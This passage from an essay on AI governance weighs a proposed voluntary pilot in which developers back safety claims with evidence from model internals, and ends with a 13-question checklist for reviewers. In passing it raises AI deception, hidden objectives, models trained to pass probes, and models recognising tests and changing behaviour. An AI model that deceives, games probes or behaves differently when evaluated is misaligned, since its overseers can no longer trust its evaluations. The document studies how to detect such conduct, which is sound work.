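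Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that internal evidence could itself create false confidence. A probe can give the same result every time without measuring the right thing, and a developer might train a model to score well on the probe. Their answer is to combine three separate lines of evidence and treat none as decisive. Because they accept that methods for examining a model's internals are still immature, they propose a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement.

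In the pilot, a developer would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would support this claim with a probe, an experiment showing that refusals drop when certain components are disabled, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. A verifier would repeat the work within a fixed computing budget, on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publish the result whether or not the replication succeeded.

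The pilot would give outsiders something they rarely have now, but it would not fully solve the problem that motivates it. A claim that a model reliably refuses certain requests is easier to test than a claim that it has no hidden objective. The disabling experiment is an ablation, so it also would not identify what the components compute.

The pilot's minimum score for the probe may also be misleading. Seth and Sankarapu base it partly on a study in which probes separated honest from deceptive answers with scores between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Results from Cooney and colleagues suggest that a probe could meet this minimum on one kind of deception and miss another.

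An interchange test would be a useful addition, and the final check might fit the example budget of one day on an Nvidia H100 chip. That check would take about two hours for 10,600 short trials on a model with 70 billion parameters. But the search for the variables, at 2 million trials, would take more than two weeks, without counting the computation for gradients. A verifier could therefore check the developer's alignment map but would have to rely on the developer's records of how it was found.

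For now, the best-supported policy is to give qualified auditors access to model internals and require developers to disclose what they tried. Requiring every model to pass a test of its internals would be premature, since no test can yet establish the most important claims that something is absent from a model. Until one can, safety cases should make narrower claims. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider their position if, for example, behavioural evaluators began to catch hidden objectives routinely without evidence from model internals.

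The law does not clearly settle the matter. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. They checked the text of California's SB 53 and concluded that it accepts behavioural tests and documentation as evidence. The EU's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu note that it sets no fidelity threshold or method for checking this.

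New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents from January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. These duties do not by themselves require anyone to examine a model's activations, though an Illinois audit might, depending on the statute's wording and the standards auditors adopt.

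### A checklist for reviewers

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. These questions are therefore a minimum for any safety case that relies on a causal explanation of a network:

1. What decision does the case support, and what harm could follow if the case is wrong?
2. Does the case claim that a mechanism is present, that an output depends on a variable, that an explanation is complete, or that a mechanism is absent? If it claims absence, how often did the same search find planted mechanisms?
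3. Which model version, instructions, tools and permissions does the case cover, and which changes require new tests?
4. How many high-level models did the auditor or an AI agent try, and which rivals still fit the results?
5. How did the auditor determine each variable's value, and how far would the score move if some labels were wrong?
6. Did the auditor choose the type of alignment map, the input and intervention distributions and the passing score before seeing any results?
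7. Did the same search fail, as it should, on untrained networks and with algorithms known to be wrong?
8. Does the score count only swaps that should change the output, and do the failures cluster on one kind of input?
9. What share of real use do the tests represent, and what happens to requests outside it?
10. Could the model have recognised the tests, and did the auditor check whether this affected its behaviour?
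11. If all the evidence is correct, does the safety claim follow, or could the same harm happen in another way?
12. Which simplifications does the case use, and could their errors change the decision?
13. Can an independent team repeat the experiments, including those that failed?
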